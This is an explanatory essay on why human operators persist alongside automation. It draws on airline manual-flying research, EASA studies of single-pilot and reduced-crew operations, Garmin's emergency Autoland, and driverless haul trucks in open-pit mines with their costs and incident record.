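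Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The pilot flying had never made a visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator. When it presented its findings, the NTSB described him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills", and said the instructor beside him had not intervened in time. It recommended that Asiana's pilots fly manually more often.

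Lack of practice was only part of the explanation. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, told a hearing that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", according to the pilots' association AOPA. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* notes that the board did not consider the pilots' certification or qualifications to be factors. The pilots had met the formal requirements, so these were a poor guide to whether they could land without the usual aids.

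The accident conflicts less with the simulator study than it first seems to, because the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had all practised a lot of hand flying early in their training. The researchers warned that their results might not hold if training put less emphasis on it. Occasional manual landings may preserve a skill that a pilot once learned thoroughly, but may not be enough to teach it.

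### What regulators recommend

The US regulator's *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022) advises that every airline pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise on ordinary flights. The European regulator's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (EASA, 2025) also encourages practice but is more cautious, asking airlines to assess carefully when it is safe, taking account of weather, traffic and workload. Neither document is binding.

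Some European airlines encourage pilots to switch off the automation whenever possible below a certain height, while others require full automation except during take-off and landing. If an airline with the stricter policy also made automatic landing routine, its pilots would lose most of the manual flying they still do outside the simulator.

Airlines also discourage practice without meaning to. They routinely analyse flight data for unusual manoeuvres, and some pilots avoid hand flying because they fear that a small deviation will count against them, according to a comment in a survey of 23 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). The headline is stronger than the evidence, since the survey asked training managers and chief pilots for their views and did not test anyone. Of those respondents, 30% said they knew little about their own pilots'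 manual skills. A separate analysis of flight data from one airline outside Europe found that 25% to 30% of pilots used significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, which the presenter considered poor technique.

### Emergency landing in small aircraft

In small aircraft, which often have only one pilot, automatic landing is a backup in case the pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland starts when anyone on board presses a button, and starts by itself in some emergencies. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces its position by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Regulators first certified it in 2020, when it cost $170,000 on one single-engine model, including extra equipment. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but only one use in a real emergency had been recorded.

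Garmin Autoland was first activated in service on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The system took over automatically and landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It broadcast a message about "pilot incapacitation", but neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the aircraft's operator as saying that both had put on oxygen masks immediately. The operator told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that the pilots chose to leave the system on because the situation was complex.

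Garmin executive Phil Straub told The Air Current that the reliability expected of airliners, no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, would have made the company's emergency landing system too expensive for much of its market. Regulators accepted a lower standard because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody able to fly it. But an affordable emergency system is not a cheap replacement for a pilot on normal flights. A system that failed once in every thousand landings would be an excellent choice for passengers whose only pilot had collapsed, but if it handled every landing at an airport with 500 a day, it would fail about every other day.

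The King Air pilots were also supervising a system that Garmin had not designed to be supervised. They had the authority to cancel it and said through their company that they were ready to. But the system limited their use of the radio, and its manual did not mention that it could not perform a go-around. The Air Current concludes that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, whether or not they had the information they needed. This is very close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

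## The second airline pilot

Airlines have removed the flight engineer, and manufacturers have asked EASA, the European regulator, to consider allowing flights with fewer than two pilots in the cockpit. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", a flight carries two pilots, but during the cruise one sleeps while the other flies alone. Under "single-pilot operations", one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing.

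EASA commissioned a study of whether either arrangement could be as safe as today's flights. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this for flights on which one pilot sleeps. A companion paper on flights with one pilot throughout, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), lists several serious unsolved problems.

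### How the proposals would work

A solo period during cruise could begin only if the autopilot was on, the aircraft had no serious faults, and the crew expected no bad weather or closed airspace ahead. The pilots would go over the state of the aircraft, the route and what to do in an emergency, and then one would leave the cockpit to sleep. Manufacturers have in mind a period of 120 to 150 minutes. Under the plan, the sleeping pilot would be woken early if the other became too busy or faced a difficult decision.

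Pilots already fly alone for shorter periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control again. This is probably the manufacturers' best precedent, although the new solo periods would last about three times as long.

One person can also fly a small jet. EASA has certified several, including the HondaJet, to fly with one pilot if equipment such as the autopilot is working. But European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Rutten and colleagues reject simply extending the small-aircraft rules to today's airliners, because regulators accept a lower level of safety in small aircraft.

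Something would therefore have to replace the second pilot. An airline could train a flight attendant as a back-up, but it would be hard to keep that person in practice, and a cargo airline might have to add someone to the flight. Automation could take over the second pilot's work. Or a pilot on the ground could watch several flights and give full attention to any that got into trouble. This would need a secure and reliable radio link, and it would save money only if the supervision ratio, the number of aircraft that one person watches, was above one. Otherwise the airline would still employ two pilots per flight, and they would find it harder to talk to each other.

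### What airlines would save

Airlines now put extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can take turns resting. Letting one pilot sleep while the other flies is meant to allow two pilots to cover these flights, which would save the airline the wages of a third.

In an invented example, a pilot costs an airline $250 per flight hour. Leaving the third pilot off a 13-hour flight saves $3,250, or about $1.1 million a year for an aircraft that makes 350 such flights. The airline would weigh this saving against the price of a more automated cockpit and extra training.

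Rutten and colleagues expect no such saving at present. They examined an airline's costs, including fuel, maintenance, airport charges and insurance, and found that solo periods would leave most of them unchanged. Training would cost somewhat more. Manufacturers would have to develop systems to detect a pilot who has collapsed, keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot takes over, and brief the returning pilot. Rutten and colleagues give no figures for these costs. They say that airlines might benefit if regulators also extended crews' maximum duty time, but they found no sign that regulators intended to.

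This forecast depends more on the law than on the technology. The study defines the arrangement as a way to extend flight time by letting pilots rest on board, but examines it under existing duty limits, which largely rule that out. If a two-person crew may not work longer than before, an airline still needs the third pilot on a very long flight, so it saves nothing and can never recover the cost of the new cockpit. Longer duty limits would restore the saving.

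Flying with one pilot throughout would save a wage on every flight, long or short, so the saving does not depend on duty limits in the same way. It would also require the technology to do much more.

### How pilots check each other

At any moment one pilot flies and the other monitors. Suppose a controller tells the crew to climb to 35,000 feet. The monitoring pilot repeats the instruction over the radio, and the flying pilot enters the new altitude into the autopilot. The monitoring pilot compares the number on the display with the one they both heard. Then both watch whether the aircraft levels off at 35,000 feet. If something doesn't match, the monitoring pilot speaks up, and can take the controls if the flying pilot doesn't respond.

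This routine can catch a misheard instruction, a mistyped number or a failing autopilot, so it provides oversight of both the colleague and the machine. A pilot flying alone can repeat every step, but one who mishears the assigned altitude as 37,000 feet will enter 37,000 and see nothing wrong on the display. Rutten and colleagues warn that a person checking their own work can cause both the error and the failure to notice it.

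Crews have a similar routine for larger decisions, such as where to land in an emergency. They review the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits of each, then decide, act, and check the result. A computer could probably check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues say that current technology certainly cannot check every task and decision. They also worry about faults that set off no alarm. If someone on the ground broadcasts false satellite signals, the aircraft may show a plausible but wrong position, and only an alert and experienced pilot is likely to notice.

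Pilots also watch each other's health. In a simulation study published in 1971, one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. A colleague can see closing eyes, sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical action, and can ask what is wrong.

Subtle incapacitation seems fairly common. About 6,300 people responded to the EASA study's survey of pilots, and 4,161 of them gave information about incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed a subtle case in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once or twice a year for someone who flies 800 hours a year. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, so the figure probably includes a lot of ordinary tiredness. It also leaves out every case that respondents did not notice.

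Records from the 1980s suggest that a second pilot can prevent deaths when the other is incapacitated. According to a US regulator's advisory document cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots were incapacitated on scheduled American airline flights 51 times between 1980 and 1989, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with a single pilot. The aircraft also differed, so the lack of a second pilot may not explain the whole difference in deaths. Some small aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency.

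The second pilot meets the five conditions for oversight better than the flight engineer did. Both pilots have the same instruments, the same basic training and a set of controls, and both could die in a crash. Even so, a second pilot can intervene too late, as the instructor on Asiana Flight 214 did. The hardest conditions to guarantee are enough time to act near the ground and attention during a long, dull cruise.

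### The simulator experiments

Rutten and colleagues took scenarios describing how two pilots coordinate a flight, control the aircraft, manage its route and deal with emergencies. They then re-examined these scenarios with one pilot asleep, drawing on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, the survey and two simulator experiments.

One experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lighter, but said they were bored throughout. During the solo period, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and on a real solo flight nobody would have been beside them to notice.

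When the solo period ended early, crews dealt with an engine fire as well as crews did on an ordinary flight. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so this is weak evidence of how crews would handle a fire that breaks out while one pilot is asleep. Crews also found it difficult to work as a team again after the interruption, though the researchers had not given them a procedure for briefing the returning pilot.

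The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, but earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The 150-minute period used in the experiments included time to wake up, recover and be briefed. If recovery took the full 35 minutes, the resting pilot would have less than two hours to sleep.

The other experiment, in an Airbus A350 simulator, tested normal flight and emergencies. Most participants found it hard to follow the rule that a pilot who has just woken must wait before taking part. Several called a fixed waiting time artificial and thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and watch. Dropping the rule would not solve the problem, since groggy people are poor judges of their own alertness.

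The clearest example of why cross-checking matters came during a passenger's medical emergency. A pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot came back and the two went through the decision together. One error is not enough to estimate how often lone pilots make such mistakes. Pilots who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had a lighter workload than those who waited, so a lone pilot also has to recognise early that they will need help.

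Some of the problems were clear without simulator tests. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds in which they can still act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The pilot flying alone would also have to stay strapped in, unable to go to the toilet. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, which is less than the longest solo period. A lone pilot who could not wait would have to hand the controls to the other pilot, who might still be half asleep.

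### Finding a replacement for the watching colleague

Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that aircraft designed for solo periods would have a system to monitor the pilot, but did not explain how it would work or how much it could detect. The researchers therefore looked at the technology they could find and judged that none of it was as good as a co-pilot.

Cameras can measure how often and for how long a pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses and changing light may make the measurements unreliable. Sensors attached to the body could measure more, but pilots are unlikely to accept them, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Software could look for illogical inputs, but during the cruise a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods. The aircraft could ask the pilot to press a button at intervals, as some trains do with their drivers. Designers would have to avoid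 both false alarms and interruptions to more important work.

A member of the cabin crew could also check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, nobody would find out for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the colleagues in the 1971 simulation needed. The crew member might miss a subtle problem, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

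A delay of this kind is more dangerous near the ground. With one pilot for the whole flight, the aircraft would have to detect a collapse almost instantly during take-off or landing and then carry on by itself, which might mean abandoning the take-off, or choosing an airport, flying there and landing. Rutten and colleagues conclude that such an aircraft must in practice be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unexpected happened, a combination of boredom and responsibility that Bainbridge described in 1983. If an airline owned such an aircraft, it is unclear why it would stop at removing one pilot.

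Few people took part in the study's experiments, so they could easily have missed real differences in performance. The researchers also could not judge whether manufacturers' systems would solve the problems, because the manufacturers withheld details. They found that nobody had demonstrated equal safety, which is a weaker finding than that the flights would be more dangerous. It is still enough for a regulator to refuse permission, because those proposing the change have to prove that it is safe.

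### How alert is the second pilot?

Cross-checking depends on the second pilot being awake. In October 2026 the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, published a survey of about 7,200 pilots by the consultancy Baines Simmons. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit during the previous four weeks. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, describes these as episodes of sleep that typically last a few seconds.

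*Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit* (Leff, 2026) reports that the question also covered pilots whose heads had nodded or who had fought to keep their eyes open. The 77% in the headlines is therefore an upper limit on how many respondents had fallen asleep. Participation was voluntary, so tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, and the association that paid for the survey wants stricter rules on fatigue. Still, the answers about reporting are worrying however many microsleeps there were. About 24% said that when they were too tired to fly, they usually flew anyway without reporting it, and 69% had at least some concern about what would happen if they refused to extend a working day.

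Drowsiness makes the second pilot a weaker check, but it also makes flying with only one pilot riskier. If each pilot slept for 1% of an eight-hour flight, a lone pilot would leave the aircraft unwatched for nearly five minutes in total. Two pilots who dozed off independently would both be asleep at once for only about three seconds. The real benefit is smaller, because two pilots on the same flight are tired for the same reasons at the same time of night.

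The manufacturers' side can also cite the survey. A pilot who sleeps properly in a bunk for part of the cruise might be more alert for the landing, when alertness matters most. Leff mentions a 2024 field study in which pilots who had taken a planned nap in the cockpit reacted better before the descent. Rutten and colleagues agree that solo periods would give pilots more opportunities to rest, but could not say whether the pilots would end up less tired. An airline could also get this benefit by carrying a third pilot, so that no one is left alone in the cockpit.

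### The attack on the flydubai captain

A second pilot can also be a danger. On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of flydubai flight FZ1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. On 9 October, prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates alleged that the co-pilot, aged 29, had planned to seize the aircraft and crash it into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport (Pavithran, 2026, *flydubai incident*).

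The captain fought back and tried to call for help. A pilot travelling on board to operate the return flight saw the cockpit door opening and closing repeatedly and used the access code to get in. He, a cabin crew member and several passengers rescued the captain and restrained the attacker. The captain and co-pilot assigned to the return flight then landed the plane at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. An earlier Al-Monitor report, *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026), credited the injured captain with opening the door, which is compatible with the prosecutors' version.

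The physical attack is better supported than the alleged plot. A forensic examination found recent head injuries that matched an axe, and prosecutors said this agreed with what the captain, the suspect and other witnesses had told them. The evidence for the plot includes a detailed confession that the suspect reportedly made with a lawyer present, saying he had acted alone. When the prosecutors spoke, investigators were still reviewing recordings and looking for accomplices, and no court had tested the allegations. An Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, *UAE says co-pilot attacked captain on FlyDubai flight with cockpit's crash axe* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said the co-pilot had previously been flagged over extremism concerns.

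The attack partly supports both sides. Without a co-pilot, this captain would not have had an attacker beside him, but if the attacker had been the only pilot, nobody in the cockpit could have resisted. If every pilot has the same tiny chance of being hostile, a crew of two is twice as likely as a crew of one to include a hostile pilot, so the second pilot makes the flight safer only if other people stop more than half of such attacks. We cannot tell from one case whether they do. This attack was stopped only because the captain resisted and another pilot outside the cockpit knew the door code.

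Solo periods in the cruise would be worse than either arrangement in this respect. The flight would still carry two pilots, either of whom might be hostile, and each could be alone at the controls for two hours or more at a time. Rutten and colleagues also note that a security threat could keep the sleeping pilot from returning to the cockpit, depending on where the rest area is.

### The campaign to keep two pilots

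Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of the cruise, and that new equipment and procedures can make up for the absence of the second. Airbus said in a 2022 presentation, which Rutten and colleagues summarise, that it wanted to simplify the cockpit, reduce the risk of error, give pilots more help with failures, deal with drowsiness and incapacitation, and allow safe toilet breaks. These aims closely match the problems that the EASA study later identified, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can build what a safe solo flight would need.

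The subject was sensitive enough to affect how the researchers ran the study. They consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as airlines and pilots' associations. But Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo (2025) say in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project team and EASA decided against opening a LinkedIn account or appearing at public events, partly because of growing attention from unions.

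On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced it was joining "Safety Starts with 2", a campaign led by the American pilots' union ALPA and the international pilots' federation IFALPA. According to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, this brought cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers into the dispute. The federation was acting on a resolution from its 2024 congress, where participating unions represented nearly 16.5 million transport workers.

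The unions say that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can replace each other. The EASA study supports all three points. The unions' slogan, "One pilot means no backup", is accurate for a flight with only one pilot on board, but it overstates the case against solo periods, when a second pilot is on board but asleep and slow to arrive. ITF's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, also claims that decades of industry research show the risks outweigh any economic benefit. The EASA study does not go that far, since it did not quantify the risks or the benefit.

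The unions also argue that co-pilots learn to be captains by flying with captains. If airlines flew with a single pilot, they would have to find another way to give beginners that experience. This cost would appear only years later, when the last captains who had trained as co-pilots retired.

Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so neither is a neutral judge of the risk. EASA accepts that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that leaving one pilot alone at the controls for part of a flight is as safe as flying with two. Its rulemaking now concentrates on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It leaves open the longer-term possibility of a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce the workload, monitor the crew's alertness and guard against security threats.

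### Why the second pilot is still there

No working replacement for the second airline pilot exists, so the cost of automation doesn't explain why the job survives. Even if airlines could get today's most advanced cockpit for free, they would still have to employ the second pilot. Cost is instead a reason to remove the second pilot, since the savings on wages are what make the proposals attractive.

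The second pilot's job survives in large part because machines can't do all of it. One person and an autopilot can already manage an uneventful cruise, but no machine is as good as another pilot at checking a colleague's decisions or noticing that the colleague is ill.

The law itself also affects whether a plane has a second pilot. Small aircraft lack the same capabilities, yet operators fly them commercially with one pilot where regulators allow it. Rutten and colleagues explain that an airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers, so regulators demand more protection against a rare disaster. The two-pilot rule makes airlines pay for that protection, even though they would bear only part of the damage.

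Changing the rule would not be enough to remove the second pilot from large aircraft. A manufacturer would still have to show during certification that one person could handle the workload and reach the necessary controls in every expected situation. Unions might then try to keep the job through their contracts, as they did with the third seat in the Boeing 737. They do not need to now because the law already requires two pilots.

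Better monitoring technology could weaken the case for that law, but EASA wants manufacturers to prove any new system on ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews.

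## Driverless mine trucks and the people who still work around them

Mining companies have used driverless trucks commercially since 2008, yet people still drive most of the trucks in the world's open-pit mines. Driverless trucks can already replace these drivers, whereas the second airline pilot has no working replacement, so cost is a more plausible reason for keeping the drivers. At mines that have switched, people still load the trucks, maintain the roads and run the control room.

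### How a driverless haul truck works

A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher or a waste dump. A driverless one follows lanes on a digital map of the mine, using satellite positioning to stay inside them. Control-room staff add and move the lanes as the digging advances. When the truck gets a job, the control system reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, called its permission line, and the truck may drive only there.

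People drive water carts, bulldozers, graders and pickup-sized "light vehicles" on the same roads as the driverless trucks. Each vehicle normally carries a unit that broadcasts its position and a screen that shows the driver where the trucks are about to go. The system also sets a virtual safety zone around the vehicle. If a vehicle strays into the path a truck has been cleared to take, the truck brakes.

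Laser scanners and other sensors on the truck detect obstacles that are not on the map, but do not identify them well. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) summarises a study of BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in which the trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle without a broadcasting unit. Mine staff also told the two researchers that obstacle detection did not work well in reverse.

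A driverless truck stops if it loses its radio link. This is usually safest, but sudden braking can cause problems, and trucks at Jimblebar often left their lanes when the network failed. A truck that has stopped for safety reasons goes into "exception mode", with all its brakes on. It can start moving again by itself once the reason for stopping has gone.

### Where the trucks are

The research firm GlobalData tracks driverless trucks at surface mines. The trade site Mining Technology published GlobalData's counts for 2022, 2024 and 2025. The newest figures are in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

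| Driverless haul trucks | May 2022 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,068 | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |
| China | 69 | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Australia | 706 | 927 | 1,024 | not given |

China accounted for 87% of the growth between July 2024 and July 2025. Canada had 344 trucks and Chile 208 at the end of that period. The 2025 forecast put the worldwide total at nearly 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, but the count passed that within a year. The 2026 total includes trucks that have the equipment but may still have drivers, so it overstates how many run without drivers.

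Suppliers report even larger numbers. The Chinese company EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks, according to the trade magazine Skillings, and its rival CiDi reports over 1,900. These are cumulative totals, which include any trucks no longer in use.

### Why many mines keep their drivers

Driverless haulage has a high fixed cost. Besides equipping each truck, a mine needs a private radio network, precise positioning, a control room and a lot of training. Much of this costs about the same for ten trucks as for forty, so large mines have the advantage under the break-even rule.

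Price (2016), in *Autonomous Haulage Systems*, examined a theoretical medium-sized mine and called the commercial argument "particularly compelling". Pitts, writing in Skillings, gives the example of a copper mine with 40 very large trucks that spends $2.5 million per truck, including its share of the infrastructure, for a total of $100 million. The mine saves 50 cents on each of the 90 million tonnes it moves in a year, or $45 million, so it recovers its money in about 2.2 years. In practice it would take longer, because productivity often falls in the first year.

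A small mine might refuse to automate because it would spread the shared costs over fewer trucks. Suppose, using an invented split, that $60 million of the same $100 million pays for shared infrastructure and the rest is $1 million per truck. A mine with ten trucks would spend $70 million to save about $11 million a year, and would take more than six years to recover the money. If its ore will run out in five years, it would do better to keep its drivers unless it can move or sell the equipment, even though the driverless trucks would work just as well there.

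Low wages also lengthen the payback period. Langford, also in Skillings, puts it at three to six years in Australia and North America, and typically seven to twelve in parts of Africa and South America. These are trade-magazine estimates, so the regional difference is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Driverless trucks save money beyond wages because they keep running through lunch breaks and shift changes. Rollins cites a historical comparison in which Rio Tinto's driverless trucks ran about 700 more hours a year than its conventional ones, at roughly 15% lower cost.

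China has far more driverless trucks than Australia, even though Australian drivers earn much more, so wages alone don't explain where mines automate. Large fleets help to explain the difference. A single Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420 driverless trucks in July 2025. Chinese suppliers also sell cheaper equipment. According to Tech Edition (2025), some mines cannot find enough drivers, and fewer young people want such exhausting work. Mines could presumably attract more drivers by paying more, so the shortage also makes human drivers more expensive.

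Cost is only one reason mines still employ drivers, and some mines would keep them even if driverless equipment were free. Rollins notes that driverless trucks are less suited to pits that change quickly, narrow roads and traffic that includes manual vehicles. *Machine Situational Awareness*, McNinch's presentation to a mining safety partnership, lists unclear rules and liability as barriers, along with the time needed to earn back the investment. Singh's *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (2026) adds a shortage of skills.

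Still, the driver at a small mine with ordinary roads is a much clearer example of someone whose job survives because automation costs too much than anyone in a cockpit, except perhaps the last flight engineers. The same driverless truck already does this job at larger mines, and the small mine doesn't use it because of the price.

That barrier is getting lower. At the Havana Pit gold mine in Western Australia, EACON has fitted its system to just six existing trucks. Heidelberg Materials, which makes building materials, has agreed to put another supplier's system on more than 100 trucks at its sites around the world. A supplier that serves many small sites can spread the cost of developing its software across all of them. Simulations cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that automating smaller trucks could raise productivity more than automating big ones. One reason to buy enormous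 trucks is that each needs only one driver at a time, which no longer matters when the trucks are driverless.

### The work people still do

People still work at a mine after its trucks become driverless. When the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona automated its 33 trucks, its owner said it kept more than 200 drivers by retraining them and moving them to other jobs. Companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that they had made nobody redundant. These are the companies' own accounts, and a company that keeps its current drivers may still hire fewer people later.

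Loading is the most important job that people still do by hand. Researchers were already working on automatic excavators in the 1990s, but the products on sale in 2023 only assisted the operator. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a 2011 assessment that the cost and risk of a fully automatic excavator outweighed the benefits, and they expected none soon. Since they found no mine using such a machine, missing capability is a better explanation than cost. But there is also little money in solving the problem, because one excavator fills many trucks, so its operator's wage is spread over far more rock than a truck driver's. Some Chinese mines have operators control excavators remotely instead. The trade site CNMRA reports 32 of these excavators at one mine, each still needing a person to run it.

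Suitable machines exist for some road work. Suppliers were automating water carts by 2023, and a few mines used bulldozers that repeat simple pushes by themselves while one person supervises up to four. Cost and slow adoption probably explain why many drivers remain in these jobs. Clearing spilled rock around a busy excavator is less repetitive, so the limits of the machines may matter more there, and it is less clear whether a machine could yet replace a grader driver. Driverless trucks also make good roads more important. One water cart driver said the roads had become rougher since the driverless trucks arrived, because the trucks kept to the same tracks.

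Drilling holes for explosives has been automatic at some surface mines since 2014. Filling the holes with explosives was harder to automate. By 2023 developers had demonstrated it underground but were still working on it for surface mines, which again suggests that capability was the main obstacle.

Mechanics and tyre fitters stay for a different reason. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues point out in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* that people still have to clean, service and maintain automated equipment. Even if a driverless truck cost nothing, it would still need new tyres, and it would need them more often if it ran for more hours. Automation also adds some maintenance work on sensors, software and radio networks.

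Someone must also recover trucks that have stopped. A worker drives out, climbs into the cab, switches the truck to manual and moves it. Remote control can replace some of these trips, but not when the truck stopped because its radio link failed. By August 2026, some suppliers were trying to coordinate all the machines in a mine, not just the trucks. *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes the remaining problem as proving that this can work at commercial scale.

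### The safety record

Driverless trucks protect the people who used to drive them. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck in Western Australia, and a tyre exploded and damaged the empty cab. A few months later, another driverless truck slid on a wet ramp, spun through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. Drivers also escape years of vibration, dust and fatigue. The potential benefit is large, because the United States had 91 fatal accidents related to haul trucks between 2005 and 2018, according to *Why Do Haul Truck Fatal Accidents Keep Occurring?* (Bellanca, Ryan and colleagues, 2021).

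The mining companies also report large improvements. At Jimblebar, haul truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which BHP introduced driverless trucks. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manual ones.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of automation. Jimblebar may have changed in other ways over those four years, and most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia while many of its manual ones are not. The true gap could also be wider than reported, because a computer records every emergency stop and drivers may not report all of theirs. Other differences probably don't account for all of a tenfold gap, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick accept that the collision risk is much lower.

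People in smaller vehicles are still at risk from large trucks. In July 2026 a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one of the two people inside. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) does not mention whether the truck had a driver, so the accident is not evidence for or against automation.

### What goes wrong with driverless trucks

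Haight and Burgess-Limerick did their review for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). They visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States, interviewed staff and suppliers, and read more than 150 articles. They also looked for incident reports around the world, but only Australian authorities had detailed ones.

Western Australia's public database contained summaries of 61 incidents with automated equipment between January 2010 and May 2021, and 53 of them involved haul trucks. In 18 incidents, the largest group, a vehicle with a human driver entered a truck's permission line, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. The summaries describe how driverless trucks fail, but they omit the hours driven, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

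Without drivers, the mine has nobody in the trucks to see rain, slow down and warn colleagues over the radio. The trucks cannot detect a wet road, so a person has to add a speed limit to the map. Fully Loaded, a trucking publication, reported that an empty truck at Jimblebar lost traction during a storm in March 2019 and slid into the path of a loaded one. Both trucks were driverless, and nobody was at risk.

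One driverless truck was already sliding down a ramp when it left its lane and automatically applied its emergency brakes, which can make a slide worse. Engineers concluded that it had "operated as designed", but Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, doubt that emergency braking was the best response.

### The water cart collision

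In August 2014, a night-shift controller at Jimblebar told a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop, so that it would end up under an excavator's bucket. According to *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, report number 226 from the regulator WorkSafe WA, the intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told drivers about it. The driver of a water cart coming the other way realised too late where the truck was going, and tried to swerve. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. The water cart driver had minor injuries.

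Neither person had all the information they needed. The controller could see the new loop on the map, but the driver could see only the unmarked ground and an in-cab screen. The screen was meant to show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of what it displayed. WorkSafe WA also blamed the mine's procedures for changing roads in the control system.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick classify this as a manual vehicle entering a truck's permission line. That is technically correct, but it makes the water cart seem at fault, when the controller had just sent the truck across the cart's path. The control room or the map may also have contributed more to some of the other 17 cases than the label suggests.

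### The collision at Christmas Creek

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed slowly into another that was parked. According to a press report quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the moving truck had stopped as intended when it lost its wi-fi connection. When the connection came back, its laser scanner detected the parked truck and it stayed where it was at first, but then it reversed.

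Fortescue said that nobody was hurt or in danger. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", CIO Australia reported. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, arguing that there was clearly some kind of error involving communication between the truck and the control room. Gaines's statement could be true only if "the autonomous system" excludes the radio network and the people who use it, a distinction that would not have mattered to someone parked behind the truck.

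The automatic stop worked in this case, but the restart was dangerous. A controller cannot watch or command a truck while the link is down, and has little time to work out what has changed once the link returns. Only machinery was damaged because the second truck was also empty. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that the result could have been very different if the second vehicle had been an occupied light vehicle.

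### What field workers can catch

Workers in the pit sometimes provide oversight of the machines around them. In May 2018, an automatic drilling rig in Western Australia crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because someone had set its boundary incorrectly. Nearby workers saw it behind a staffed drill and called the control room. The controller stopped it about 15 metres away. The workers were there to do another job, so the mine paid nothing extra for this protection.

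The workers had the means to intervene. They could see the cones, which the rig's software could not detect, and the rig was moving slowly enough for a radio call to work. They had no stop button, but the controller acted on their warning. They also had a strong motive to speak up because their own safety was at risk.

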